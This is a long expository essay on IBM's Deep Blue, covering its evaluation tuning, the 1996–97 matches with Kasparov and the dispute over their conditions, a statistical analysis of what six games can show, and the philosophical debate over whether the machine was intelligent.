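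Deep Blue still relied heavily on search. Campbell remarked that a chess program could have "the most horrendous errors" in its code and still play reasonable moves, because deep search made up for a great deal. He called Deep Blue a "brute force style program," though not strictly brute force.

In 1997, IBM's website denied that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence (AI). Korf (1997) replied in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that this was true only if the term meant imitating human thought. AI researchers had developed alpha-beta pruning and the evaluation function in the 1950s, largely for problems such as chess. Korf suspected that IBM avoided the label because the field had a poor reputation.

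### Where the chess knowledge came from

The 1996 match convinced the designers that speed was not enough. Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but he had found its weaknesses by then and won the last two. Its chips had arrived only three weeks before the match, its software still had errors that caused crashes, and grandmasters had given the team only limited help. Some features on the chips had no effect because the team did not yet know how to use them and had given them no value.

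For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips, and the machine became about twice as fast. The redesigned chip recognized more features, some of which the team added because of problems in the 1996 games. It could also generate moves that attacked an enemy piece and detect when a position was about to repeat, which can lead to a draw. More work on the software could have made the machine another two to four times faster, but the designers worked on chess knowledge instead, spending most of their effort between the matches on designing, testing and adjusting the evaluation.

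In his talk *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, a title he admitted was a slight exaggeration, Hsu listed "Chip speed is secondary" among his design principles. He wanted the chip to include every evaluation term found in chess books, plus terms to correct every known weakness of computers. The books, written for people, did not cover those weaknesses because people don't need warnings against moves they would never consider.

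Campbell, who had been a strong amateur player, was responsible for much of the evaluation. He and his colleagues first set the weights "off the top of our head", from their experience with Deep Thought. They then tried the machine against grandmasters and other programs, adjusted the weights, and reran a large set of test positions to check that each change had not made something else worse. The right weight for a feature depends on the rest of the position, so the software calculated new tables for each position in the game and sent them to the chips before the search.

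The grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time on testing and developing Deep Blue's chess knowledge from August 1996. He played against it daily and sent the team notes about suspicious moves. These included moves that the machine never played but had briefly displayed as part of an expected continuation, since they could also be signs of a fault. Campbell then had to work out whether the search or the evaluation was responsible, and sometimes found that the move was sound. Campbell called this work slow and painful, and it took up the vast majority of his time.

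Several other grandmasters from New York and the Spanish grandmaster Miguel Illescas tested the machine. They often struggled to put their intuitions into terms the team could program. The designers also tried automatic methods, such as choosing weights that made a shallow search predict as many grandmaster moves as possible. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher who had built a champion-level backgammon program, used neural networks to help adjust the evaluation.

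Schaeffer and Plaat thought that the evaluation had improved more than anything else since 1996, although they had only six games to judge by. Campbell later said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that the added knowledge had kept Kasparov from using "the same tricks he used in 1996". Because speed and knowledge increased together, the match result alone cannot show how much each contributed. But the machine did more than repeat what its advisers could do. Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version that ran on a single workstation, beat the project's own grandmasters by better than three to one. The grandmasters could tell the team what to look for in a position, but could not apply that advice to millions of positions a second.

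The machine did not learn from its opponent during the match. To change how it played, the team adjusted the weights between games. Hsu had also provided a connection for an external circuit that could recognize new features, in case Kasparov found a weakness that adjusting the weights could not correct, but the team never used it.

### What another game would have required

Even a small change to the rules of chess would have stopped Deep Blue from working. Campbell pointed out that a grandmaster might dislike a slight change to the way pawns move but could adapt, while Deep Blue would have needed new programming and perhaps new hardware. The rules were in the wiring between the cells of the chip, and the cells for each side's third rank had extra circuits for the pawn's two-square first move. The original version of the chip had taken more than three years to design.

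A different game would have required much more:

- **The chips.** The designers would have had to replace the circuits that generated moves and those that scored positions, since both assumed chess pieces on an eight-by-eight board.
- **The weights.** Values for features such as pins and king safety would have been useless in a game without pins or kings, so experts in the new game would have had to begin the testing again.
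- **The books and databases.** The method behind the extended book could have worked with records of expert play in another game, but the scores themselves applied only to chess positions. The endgame databases would have been of no use.
- **The search.** Minimax and alpha-beta work for many two-player games, and so do the methods for sharing a search among processors. The rules for extending forcing lines would have needed changes wherever they referred to checks or passed pawns.

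The supercomputer was a general-purpose machine. IBM says Deep Blue's architecture was later used in financial modeling and drug development. The chess chips could not have contributed to those uses because they could only play chess.

Hsu thought his team could use the skills it had acquired to master other games. He considered shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, a good candidate because it was more complex but similar in character. He expected Go to remain out of reach for some time. For either game, people would have had to study it and build another machine.

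*General game playing*, an overview of a later competition sponsored by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, contrasts the entrants with Deep Blue. Each program had to accept a formal description of a game and play it effectively without human help, so its programmers could not design a method for that game in advance, the way Deep Blue's programmers had for chess.

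## The matches of 1996 and 1997 and what six games can prove

Deep Blue and Kasparov played two matches of six games each. In Philadelphia in February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game and became the first computer to beat a reigning champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to take the match 4–2. In the fifth game, the IBM team turned down his offer of a draw and lost.

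The rematch took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. Kasparov's rating had reached 2,820, the level at which programs would catch up, by the forecast in the Dr. Dobb's article. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, most experts still thought he would score at least four points. He won game 1, lost games 2 and 6, and drew the other three, for a total of 2½.

### The games that decided the rematch

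Kasparov won game 1 with the slow, long-term play that computers handled badly. Near the end, Deep Blue made a very bad move in a position that was already lost, and its team resigned. In *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a radio report by Foo (2014), Campbell explained that a bug had made the machine drop the move it was calculating and play a random one. Campbell suspected that Kasparov had looked for a deep reason behind the move and had overestimated the machine from then on.

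Kasparov replied through his aide Mig Greengard that this was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on him. Other evidence supports the denial. In *A new era*, Michael Khodarkovsky, who belonged to Kasparov's team, and Shamkovich recall that Deep Blue played game 1 the way they were used to seeing computers play. Their doubts began with game 2.

In game 2, Kasparov chose a blocked position, the kind in which people usually did better than programs, but Deep Blue outplayed him. At move 37, it could have won pawns by moving its queen to b6, and Kasparov expected a computer to take them. It moved a bishop to e4 instead, which left him no way to fight back. He resigned eight moves later.

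Chess players on the Internet soon found that Kasparov could have drawn. Moving his queen to e3 would have prepared a perpetual check, a series of checks that the other side cannot escape. His team waited to tell him until lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, an interview by Doggers 27 years after the match, he said he would have tried the queen move against a person, but had assumed the machine could not have overlooked it. If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

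Kasparov had the better position at some point in each of the next three games but won none of them. Schaeffer and Plaat note that he missed at least one win in game 4. In game 5 he had a pawn about to become a queen, and Deep Blue let it advance while preparing to force a draw by perpetual check.

In game 6, Kasparov chose an opening he rarely played, the Caro-Kann. On his seventh move he attacked a knight with a pawn, which The Independent's *Chess* column called a known trap. Deep Blue used the knight to capture a pawn on e6. Kasparov could take the knight, but his king was then stuck in the center under attack. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order, but Kasparov told Doggers that his team had seen a commercial program retreat the knight in this position, and that he believed Deep Blue would never take on e6.

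Hsu and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin have both said that this sacrifice had been in Deep Blue's opening book for weeks, so the machine did not have to find it by searching. The most famous move of the match therefore came from human preparation and is poor evidence of how well the machine could calculate.

### The dispute over conditions

After game 3, Kasparov suggested that a person might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves in game 2. He could not understand how a machine that found the bishop move could also overlook an "easy" draw. His team was also suspicious because the machine had taken three or four minutes over each move until move 35, and then took fifteen.

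Schaeffer and Plaat, who both worked on game-playing programs, did not find this strange. Deep Blue had first preferred to win material with its queen. As it searched deeper, the score of that line fell because Kasparov would get strong play in return. The program was designed to spend extra time in such cases, and it found that the bishop move kept its advantage without giving him those chances. It could search deep enough to find all of this, but the perpetual check was a few ply beyond its limit, so it could play an excellent move and then miss a draw.

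Hsu later blamed the missed draw on a bug, according to Doggers. Schaeffer and Plaat explain it differently, but neither explanation requires a grandmaster to have secretly helped Deep Blue. Kasparov told Doggers that IBM never showed him the variations that made winning the pawns so dangerous.

Kasparov could have had his answer sooner from the machine's logs, which recorded the lines it had considered, but IBM refused to hand them over during the match. According to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007), Benjamin's reason was that nobody expects a human opponent to reveal his analysis mid-match. Hoekenga writes that IBM gave Kasparov the printouts the day after the match, but Kasparov complained in *Time* two weeks later that they were incomplete. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, the detailed logs came out only after IBM had decommissioned the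 machine, and they showed that Deep Blue had made several big mistakes.

Kasparov eventually withdrew the charge. *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (Schaeffer, 2017), a review of his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, quotes him as saying that he used to answer "I don't know" when people asked whether Deep Blue had cheated, and that after twenty years "my answer is now 'no.'"

Kasparov's complaints about the conditions have more substance. He had asked to see Deep Blue's games before the rematch, but the contract entitled him only to games from official competitions, and the machine had played none since 1996. He blames himself for not reading the fine print. The IBM team could study games from his whole career. Deep Blue also crashed during play, more than once by his account, and he could not check what its operators did when they restarted it. Ken Thompson, who built Belle,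 was there as an observer, but Kasparov doubts that even an expert could have supervised a restart.

IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the match's sponsor, so it paid the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat did not question anyone's integrity but agreed that this was a fair concern. They added that Kasparov had not raised it in 1996, when he won.

### Publicity, a prize and no third match

IBM had planned for 90 journalists and accredited more than 300. *Newsweek* put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Saletan (1997) collected the reactions for *Slate* and found that the most common was that computers were conquering us. The *New York Times* marveled that the machine's "inscrutable face gave nothing away", and the *Boston Globe* wrote that Kasparov "was beaten by the enemies within". The *Los Angeles Times*, under the headline "In the End, Still a Pawn", instead credited the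 people who had built the computer.

Marketing analysts valued the publicity IBM gained at about $150 million, according to Saletan, while IBM's own figure was $500 million. Saletan put the cost of the machine, the match and the prize money at around $5 million. strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer* gives $20 million for developing and promoting Deep Blue. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is more than seven times the highest estimate of the cost.

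At the end of July 1997, Deep Blue's designers received the $100,000 Fredkin Prize, which had been unclaimed since 1980. Peterson (1997) reported the award that week in *Silicon Champions of the Game*. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane shared the money, according to the Los Angeles Times article *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

Kasparov challenged IBM to a third match of ten games over twenty days, with an independent organizer and all the money going to the winner. He also asked for the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent. IBM declined and retired the machine within months. Kasparov thought the company had nothing left to gain, since even a draw would have spoiled its victory. With Deep Blue retired, nobody could collect more evidence about how strong it was.

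### What a score of 3½–2½ could show

Suppose two players are equal, and each game has a one-half chance of a draw and a one-quarter chance of a win for each side. This is a reasonable model, since half the games in the 1997 match were draws. Each game then works like two tosses of a fair coin, with half a point for each head, so two heads are a win, one is a draw and none is a loss.

Six games are twelve tosses, and a player needs at least seven heads to score 3½ points. Of the 4,096 equally likely sequences of twelve tosses, the number with seven or more heads is

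792 + 495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 1,586,

and 1,586/4,096 is about 0.39. Deep Blue would therefore have won the match 39% of the time if it had been no stronger than Kasparov. Kasparov would also have won 39% of the time, and the remaining 23% or so of matches would have been tied. Even his more convincing 4–2 victory in 1996 has a probability of 19% between equal players.

Deep Blue scored 58% of the points in 1997, which corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points. The standard error of that percentage, allowing for the draws, is about 14 percentage points. The 95% range runs from 31% to 86%, or from about 140 Elo points weaker than Kasparov to 310 points stronger, though this is only a rough approximation with so few games. At the same scoring rate, Deep Blue would have needed about 65 games to rule out equal strength at the usual 95% level.

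The calculation treats the games as independent, which they probably were not. Kasparov said that game 2 haunted him for the rest of the match, and that he needed a rest day between games 5 and 6. If one defeat affected several later results, six games contain even less information than the calculation assumes.

Even at the bottom of the range, 140 points below Kasparov, Deep Blue would have been rated 2,680, which is the level of a strong grandmaster and far above the programs of the 1980s. The match proved that a machine could beat the champion, but it did not settle whether Deep Blue was the better player. Schaeffer and Plaat answered "No, at least not yet". They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to use his chances, and they pointed out that Deep Blue had not faced any other top grandmasters.

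### What a fair contest would control

More games would have reduced the effect of luck, but not of unequal conditions. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven ways in which a contest between a person and a game program can be unequal. Their list applies to the 1997 match as follows:

| What should be equal | In the 1997 match |
|---|---|
| **Input:** how each side receives information about the game | An operator typed in the moves. This matters little in chess. |
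| **Output:** how each side acts, including speed and precision | The operator moved the pieces for the machine. This also matters little. |
| **Experience:** time spent playing, and under what conditions | Kasparov had played in public for decades. Deep Blue had practiced mostly in private. |
| **Knowledge:** access to material that other people compiled | Deep Blue could look up openings and endings during play. Kasparov had to remember them. |
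| **Computation:** processing power, however one measures it | Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions a second. A master may consider a few dozen in a whole analysis. |
| **Psychology:** exposure to fear, fatigue and other states | Only Kasparov could become tired or discouraged. |
| **Common sense:** general knowledge that helps in the game | Kasparov had far more of it, but chess gives little opportunity to use it. |

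Canaan and colleagues argue that nobody could make all seven equal. If the person could also use books, notes and spare boards, it would be hard to say why he should not use a chess program too, and in the end both sides would be playing the same program's moves. If the machine were instead forbidden any technique that seemed unfair, a strict critic could forbid everything it does, since all of it is calculation. They conclude that a completely fair opponent would have to be more or less a flesh-and-blood human.

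They were asking whether a game can show that a machine has human-level intelligence. The two sides need to be equal in far fewer ways for a match to show who is better at chess. Chess players already differ in memory, calculation and nerves, and these differences count as part of their skill. It would be odd to discount Deep Blue's immunity to nerves when Kasparov had built part of his career on unsettling opponents. A match to compare chess skill mainly needs conditions that an organizer can provide: access to the opponent's earlier games, neutral officials, rules about changing or restarting the program, enough rest, and enough games.

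### Human and machine after 1997

Later matches met more of these conditions and used programs that anyone could buy. In October 2002 the new world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in Bahrain. The next year Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with a version of Fritz. Kasparov considers these programs no weaker than Deep Blue, so the draws suggest that the best players and the best machines were still about equal six years after his defeat.

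This balance soon ended. In 2005 Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware, beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½–½. In the coin model, a player has about three chances in a thousand of scoring that well against an equal. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 on an ordinary computer with two Intel processors, examining about 8 million positions a second, a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average. Kramnik, unlike Kasparov, had received a copy of the program weeks in advance. He lost one game by overlooking a checkmate on the next move, and 4–2 is not a rare score between equals. But people had now lost two major matches in a row, and programs kept improving. Kasparov dates the end of the competition to 2005 or 2006, and no major match on equal terms has followed.

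The gap is now too large for luck or match conditions to explain. Kasparov told Doggers that the best programs are rated about 3,400 and the best people between 2,800 and 2,850, a difference of roughly 600 points. By Elo's formula, the person's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(600/400)) ≈ 0.03,

or three points from a hundred games, most of them probably from draws. If each coin toss has this 3% chance of coming up heads, the person would score 3½ out of 6 about once in 57 million matches.

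Programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another, so it is uncertain exactly how those ratings compare with human ones. But even if the program were rated only 400 points higher, the person would win about one match in 37,000. A chess program on a mobile phone can now beat the strongest players, and organizers who want a close contest usually have the program start without a pawn or a piece.

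## What people said the victory showed

IBM had good reason to call Deep Blue intelligent, but it declined to. A list of questions on its website included whether the machine used artificial intelligence, and IBM's reply began, "The short answer is 'no.'" IBM explained that nobody understood human thought well enough to copy it, so the designers had relied on computing power. It said that Deep Blue "doesn't think, it reacts" and was less intelligent than the stupidest person. Taylor and Bringsjord (1997) reproduce much of the text in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, posted to a humanities mailing list.

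Korf, who traced Deep Blue's methods to early AI research, also thought the denial did harm. Computer vision, speech recognition and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists) had begun as parts of AI. As they succeeded, their researchers founded separate conferences and stopped calling their work AI. If a field keeps losing its successful parts this way, it looks like a failure whatever it achieves. IBM gave some credit to expert systems on its website, citing the opening book, but Korf pointed out that the book was a table of moves, not a set of rules. He wanted AI researchers to reclaim chess as their own problem.

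Korf's argument shows that Deep Blue was a product of AI research, but not that it was intelligent. Larry Taylor, an AI researcher, called IBM's answer "ridiculous" on the mailing list but agreed that the victory was a feat of engineering with little bearing on psychology.

People who denied that Deep Blue was intelligent usually gave one of three reasons: it only searched, it could only play chess, or it had no understanding or experience of what it was doing. They often didn't distinguish between these reasons, although each can be true without the others. For example, a machine might solve many kinds of problems using only search, or solve every kind without experiencing anything.

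### The machine only searched

In the first game of their 1996 match, Deep Blue surprised Kasparov by offering him a pawn, as he described in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. A person might offer that pawn without knowing exactly how White would win it back, because taking it broke up Black's pawns and opened the board. Kasparov believed that no computer could make that kind of judgment, and he felt that he was facing "a new kind of intelligence". He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated that it would recover the pawn six moves later. He asked whether a move is intelligent if a machine makes it "for completely different reasons" from his own, and left the question open.

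That same month, Douglas Hofstadter said in a New York Times report, reprinted as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", just as you can fly without flapping your wings. His claim was more about chess than about computers. He rejected the old premise that a machine would need whatever people need to play well, but left open the possibility that some other machine might think.

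A cruder version of the argument is that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all because it searched "blindly". The AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, thought that people who argue this misunderstand what an explanation of intelligence would look like. If someone explained Kasparov's moves by saying that part of his brain understands the position, that part's understanding would also need explaining. A real explanation has to reach steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the activity of single neurons. So even a truly intelligent computer would seem blind to anyone who inspected its steps.

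McDermott also asked how people know that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second. The usual answer is that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but he objected that people are unaware of almost everything that happens in their brains. He imagined a master whose skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. People would call it insight when the right one occurred to him, but they would be less impressed by a computer if they could watch it check the 10,000 positions one by one. McDermott concluded that introspection is "a lousy way to theorize about thinking".

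These replies defeat the argument from blindness, but they don't establish that Deep Blue thought, since a pocket calculator also works by blind steps. McDermott himself tended to agree that grandmasters do not search the way Deep Blue did.

In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described Kasparov's brain as "a massively parallel search engine" with excellent methods for ignoring unlikely moves. He argued that people who credit Kasparov with insight are only admitting that Kasparov doesn't know how he finds his moves. He also rejected the complaint that Deep Blue depended on its designers' knowledge, since Kasparov had inherited hundreds of thousands of person-years of chess from players, coaches and books.

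Dennett is right that total computation is a poor way to separate the two players. McCarthy's claim that Deep Blue used many millions of times as much computation as a person needs is plausible only if one counts just the positions a person is aware of considering. McDermott's figures for the brain, billions of neurons each carrying out hundreds of operations a second, come to at least hundreds of billions of operations a second. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions per position to match the chess chips. At 126 million positions a second, that is up to about five trillion instructions a second. A neuron's operation and a computer's instruction are very different units, but these figures don't support a ratio of many millions.

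Dennett went too far when he wrote that there was "not yet any evidence at all" that Kasparov's and Deep Blue's methods were very unlike. De Groot's experiments, which did not depend on introspection, found that masters remember real positions far better than random ones. Dennett conceded that Kasparov could extract principles from past games on his own, while Deep Blue's designers had done much of that work for the machine.

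Herbert Simon was willing to say that Deep Blue thought. He told the New York Times that human thought combines recognition with selective search, and that Deep Blue had both, in a different ratio. The difference was extreme, since a master considers dozens of positions and Deep Blue searched billions. Alpha-beta pruning is also a weak example of selectivity in Simon's sense, because it rejects a move only after the search has found a good enough reply, while a master often dismisses such a move at sight. In 1958 Simon and his colleagues had required a program to make good moves for the right reasons, but he now accepted a machine that chose its moves largely for other reasons.

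McDermott used Hofstadter's comparison with flight to reach the opposite conclusion. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't think about chess is like saying an airplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. A chess match can't settle which of them the comparison supports, because that depends on whether "thinking" describes a result that different mechanisms can produce, as "flying" does, or one particular mechanism, as "flapping" does.

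A match can, however, show how a difference in method affects play. Later in the 1996 match, Kasparov slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. By his account, Deep Blue could not relate the new position to similar ones in its database, so it began calculating and failed to find a good plan. A person would have decided that the change was meaningless and moved on. Two players can make the same move for different reasons and then play the next position quite differently, so knowing their reasons helps predict what else they can do. The designers reduced such weaknesses before the rematch, but their changes applied only to chess.

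### The machine could do nothing but play chess

McDermott accepted this objection. Deep Blue could not recognize or pick up a chess piece, or talk about the game it had just won. He thought the essence of intelligence was breadth, "the ability to react creatively to a wide variety of situations", and so agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent. Later in the same article he called it "a 'little bit' intelligent", because it knew a great deal about a very narrow area. The two statements are consistent if intelligence comes in degrees and people ordinarily call something intelligent only when it has a good deal of it.

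Deep Blue was narrow even within chess. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, listed questions it could not answer. One was whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It can't, since bishops move diagonally. That rule was built into Deep Blue's circuits, but the machine could use it only to generate moves, not to state what followed from it. It also could not answer the question "What is checkmate?"

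The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, traced the objection to René Descartes, who in 1637 proposed two ways to tell a person from a machine built to imitate one. The first was conversation, because he thought no machine could arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it. The second was to try it on many tasks. A machine might do some things better than people, but it would fail at others because each of its skills needs its own mechanism, whereas people have reason, which Descartes called a "universal instrument".

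Deep Blue fails both tests, but van Gelder still thought it had some intelligence. He distinguished formal intelligence, which works in closed domains with exact rules, from common sense, which works where nobody can list the options or say in advance what is relevant. Nothing off the board matters in chess, whereas the right answer to "How are you doing?" depends on who asks, in what tone and when. Deep Blue had a good deal of formal intelligence but no common sense, and van Gelder knew of no simple way to turn one into the other.

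Van Gelder's distinction also explains why success at chess misled people. People find chess hard and everyday conversation easy, so they assumed that once a machine could play chess well, researchers had nearly solved intelligence. Van Gelder thought researchers had completed most of the easy part of that problem.

A narrow skill can still have value, and Deep Blue's critics go too far if they deny this. A person who was brilliant at chess and hopeless at everything else would still have an unusual ability. But early researchers had hoped that a champion chess machine would reveal general powers of thought, and Deep Blue's lack of breadth is direct evidence against that hope.

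The argument was accurate about Deep Blue but was little help in predicting how soon a machine with broader abilities would arrive. Van Gelder expected researchers to solve common sense eventually but thought it "may well take centuries". McDermott expected no big breakthroughs soon and regarded neural networks as one more technique that worked some of the time. Less than thirty years later, programs built from neural networks could converse on almost any subject.

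### The machine did not know it was playing chess

David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, argued in *Time* just before the final game of the rematch that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. He granted that no person can play chess without thinking. But people can't do arithmetic without using their minds either, he argued, and when a calculator does it, they conclude that arithmetic doesn't require a mind. He thought it absurd to credit a mind to an object that wanted, feared and enjoyed nothing.

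He borrowed an argument from the philosopher Paul Ziff to show that better performance would make no difference. Programmers can make a robot behave in any way they like, so its behavior is no more evidence of feeling than the words on a phonograph record are. The comparison with a record is weaker for Deep Blue, because its designers wrote the rules but did not choose most of the moves, and Campbell often had to investigate why the machine had played one. But an unpredictable machine may also feel nothing.

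Gelernter could imagine computers becoming "better than humans at nearly everything", but he would still have said that they had no minds. His argument therefore does not show that Deep Blue was far from general intelligence, if that means the ability to solve many kinds of problem. He made one claim that does bear on ability, which is that thought consists largely of linking memories through emotion, so no computer could think without artificial emotion. He cited the poets Wordsworth and Coleridge in support of this but no experiments.

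The philosopher John Searle focused on understanding. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the thought experiment behind his view. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to pass out correct answers. To those outside he seems to understand Chinese, but he does not. Searle argued that no computer could understand Chinese merely by running those instructions as a program, because it has nothing that the man lacks.

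In 1999 John Searle applied his Chinese room argument to Deep Blue in a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In this version, a man who knows nothing about chess receives symbols that stand for positions and returns symbols that stand for moves. He could beat a champion without knowing that he was playing a game. The blog ImperialViolet (2002) quotes Searle's answer to his own question about what Deep Blue was thinking of: "Certainly not about chess". In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil protested that he had used Deep Blue to compare human and machine approaches to chess, and had never cited it as proof of superior intelligence.

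The blogger objected that the man would start to recognize patterns and avoid repeating calculations, and asked at what point he would really be playing chess. Searle could accept this, because the man would then be learning something for himself beyond following the instructions, and Searle's claim was only about the instructions.

A better reply draws on Dennett's question, "what do neurons know about chess?" Kasparov understands the game although none of his neurons does. In the same way, the man in the room is one part of a system, and his ignorance does not prove that the whole system understands nothing. Searle answered this kind of reply by saying that the man could memorize all the instructions and work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system and still not understand.

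How convincing Searle's argument is depends partly on how well people can imagine the man in the room. If he examined one position a second, he would need more than 700 years to do the search that Deep Blue did for a single move. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about what such a process would understand, which is a reason to put less weight on the picture of a baffled man. This doesn't refute Searle, who could say that speed makes no difference to meaning.

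Searle had also dismissed the machine in the New York Times for a simpler reason: he called chess mathematically trivial, because both players have perfect information and every position has an optimal move. This confuses the existence of an optimal move with knowing which move it is. In most positions Deep Blue could not establish the optimal move, and it beat Kasparov by playing well despite uncertainty about what lay beyond its search.

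Searle also asked whether the computer worried about its next move. In this match worry was mostly a handicap, since Kasparov could not get over the second game. Dennett found that a player's feelings do matter in one part of chess, the decision to resign or to offer or accept a draw. The player has to decide whether the game is still worth the time, which depends on things outside chess. Deep Blue's operators made those decisions for it.

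Dennett did not claim that Deep Blue had experiences or think the match had settled any great metaphysical issue. He suspected that people who insisted on a difference were clinging to the idea that the mind is an immaterial soul or that the brain is made of "wonder tissue". That may be true of some of them, but it describes their motives and does not answer Searle's argument. The result could not have helped either side. A machine that lost every game might still have understood something, and Searle and Gelernter would have denied that Deep Blue understood chess however well it played.

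### How Hofstadter changed his mind

Davis quotes Hofstadter's prediction, in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that any program that could beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent and "just as temperamental as people". Hofstadter suggested that such a program might respond to a request for a game by saying that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue showed that the prediction was wrong, and Hofstadter admitted it. He lowered his opinion of chess rather than conclude that the machine was intelligent. Shannon had foreseen both responses in 1950. In his book, Hofstadter had ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit, but by 1996 he thought it was intellectual without emotional depth. He expected music and writing to require a soul, and said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced either at an artistic level.

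He had now made the same kind of assumption about the arts that he had made about chess. People draw on grief, joy and a knowledge of death when they write great music, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs them to write music that listeners find great. Deep Blue had already shown that a machine can do a task well without what people rely on to do it.

Davis thought that Hofstadter had been right at a deeper level. The main theme of Hofstadter's book was the ability to step outside a system and reason about it. Davis thought Kasparov won in 1996 because he used this ability to find and exploit Deep Blue's weaknesses. Kasparov had the same ability when he lost the next match. Davis had already written that his point would stand even if a later program defeated such tactics. He may well be right, but if the point stands whichever side wins, the results of chess matches are not evidence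 for it.

Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, led Hofstadter to revise his views again. In 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that one of them, GPT-3, gave absurd answers to absurd questions and had no idea that it was doing so. A year later he told an interviewer that their progress frightened him, and that he had once thought machines of human intelligence too distant to worry about. He now listed Kasparov's defeat among the events that had shaken his confidence. In 1996 he had taken Deep Blue's success to show something about chess, but by 2023 it looked to him like an early warning. There is little technical support for the later view, because language models take almost nothing from Deep Blue's chips or search.

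### Kasparov's changing judgment

For a book of forecasts published in 1996, Kasparov predicted that no computer would beat him until at least 2010, or "maybe never", according to Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007). Deep Blue's pawn offer in February 1996 shook him, but he felt reassured once he knew how it had found the move. In the rematch, he suspected that a human had helped the machine.

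Twenty years later, Kasparov (2017) wrote in *Fortune* that Deep Blue "didn't understand chess, or even know it was playing chess", although "it played it very well". The next year he told Vanian (2018), in *Garry Kasparov Talks Artificial Intelligence, Deep Blue, and AlphaGo Zero*, that the machine was as intelligent as an alarm clock. On The James Altucher Show's *Garry Kasparov on Deep Blue, Fear, and the Future of AI*, he said Turing and Shannon had been wrong to treat chess as the ultimate test. This is unfair to Shannon, who had allowed in 1950 that it might not be.

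Kasparov's judgments after 1996 followed a pattern that McDermott had described. A move looked intelligent to him while its source was mysterious, and stopped looking intelligent when he learned that the machine had calculated it. If an explanation always has this effect, no machine that people understand could seem intelligent to them. Kasparov had a stronger reason for his low opinion of the machine, because its way of choosing moves had failed when he disrupted its opening in 1996.

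Kasparov returned to the subject in a 2026 interview with the Washington Post, which Skai.gr published in Greek translation on 1 July that year as *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. He said that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, and that the previous six months had made him surer of it. He also said that neither he nor those who predict superintelligence have a final answer to what intelligence is. That uncertainty weakens his own claim about a difference in kind as well as their confidence.

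In August, excerpts from the interview appeared in English in Friedel (2026), *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. Kasparov observed that chess and computation had proved relatively easy for machines, while walking, recognizing a face and picking up an object, which toddlers do without effort, were extraordinarily hard to automate. This described Deep Blue well, since it needed a person to move its pieces, but was less accurate about machines in 2026. A reader commented that six AI programs had failed to identify an upside-down drinking cup. Friedel, a former member of Kasparov's team, then sent a picture of one to ChatGPT, which identified it immediately.

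The following month, in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) called himself the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose his job to a machine. He wrote that AI could now do far more than embarrass a chess player, and he praised driverless cars for being much safer than human drivers. Those cars must recognize pedestrians and steer around them, skills much closer to a toddler's than to a grandmaster's.

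## When it is fair to raise the bar after a machine succeeds

Hofstadter, Kasparov and many others thought less of chess as a sign of intelligence once a machine could play it well. Such a change of mind can be an honest correction, though people who accuse AI's critics of moving the goalposts treat it as an excuse. Explaining away a machine's success is a mistake, and the opposite mistake is to take every success as progress toward general intelligence. Writers on AI had described both mistakes well before Deep Blue.

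### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In about 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed this up as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". According to *CV*, a page on his website, people usually misquote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet.

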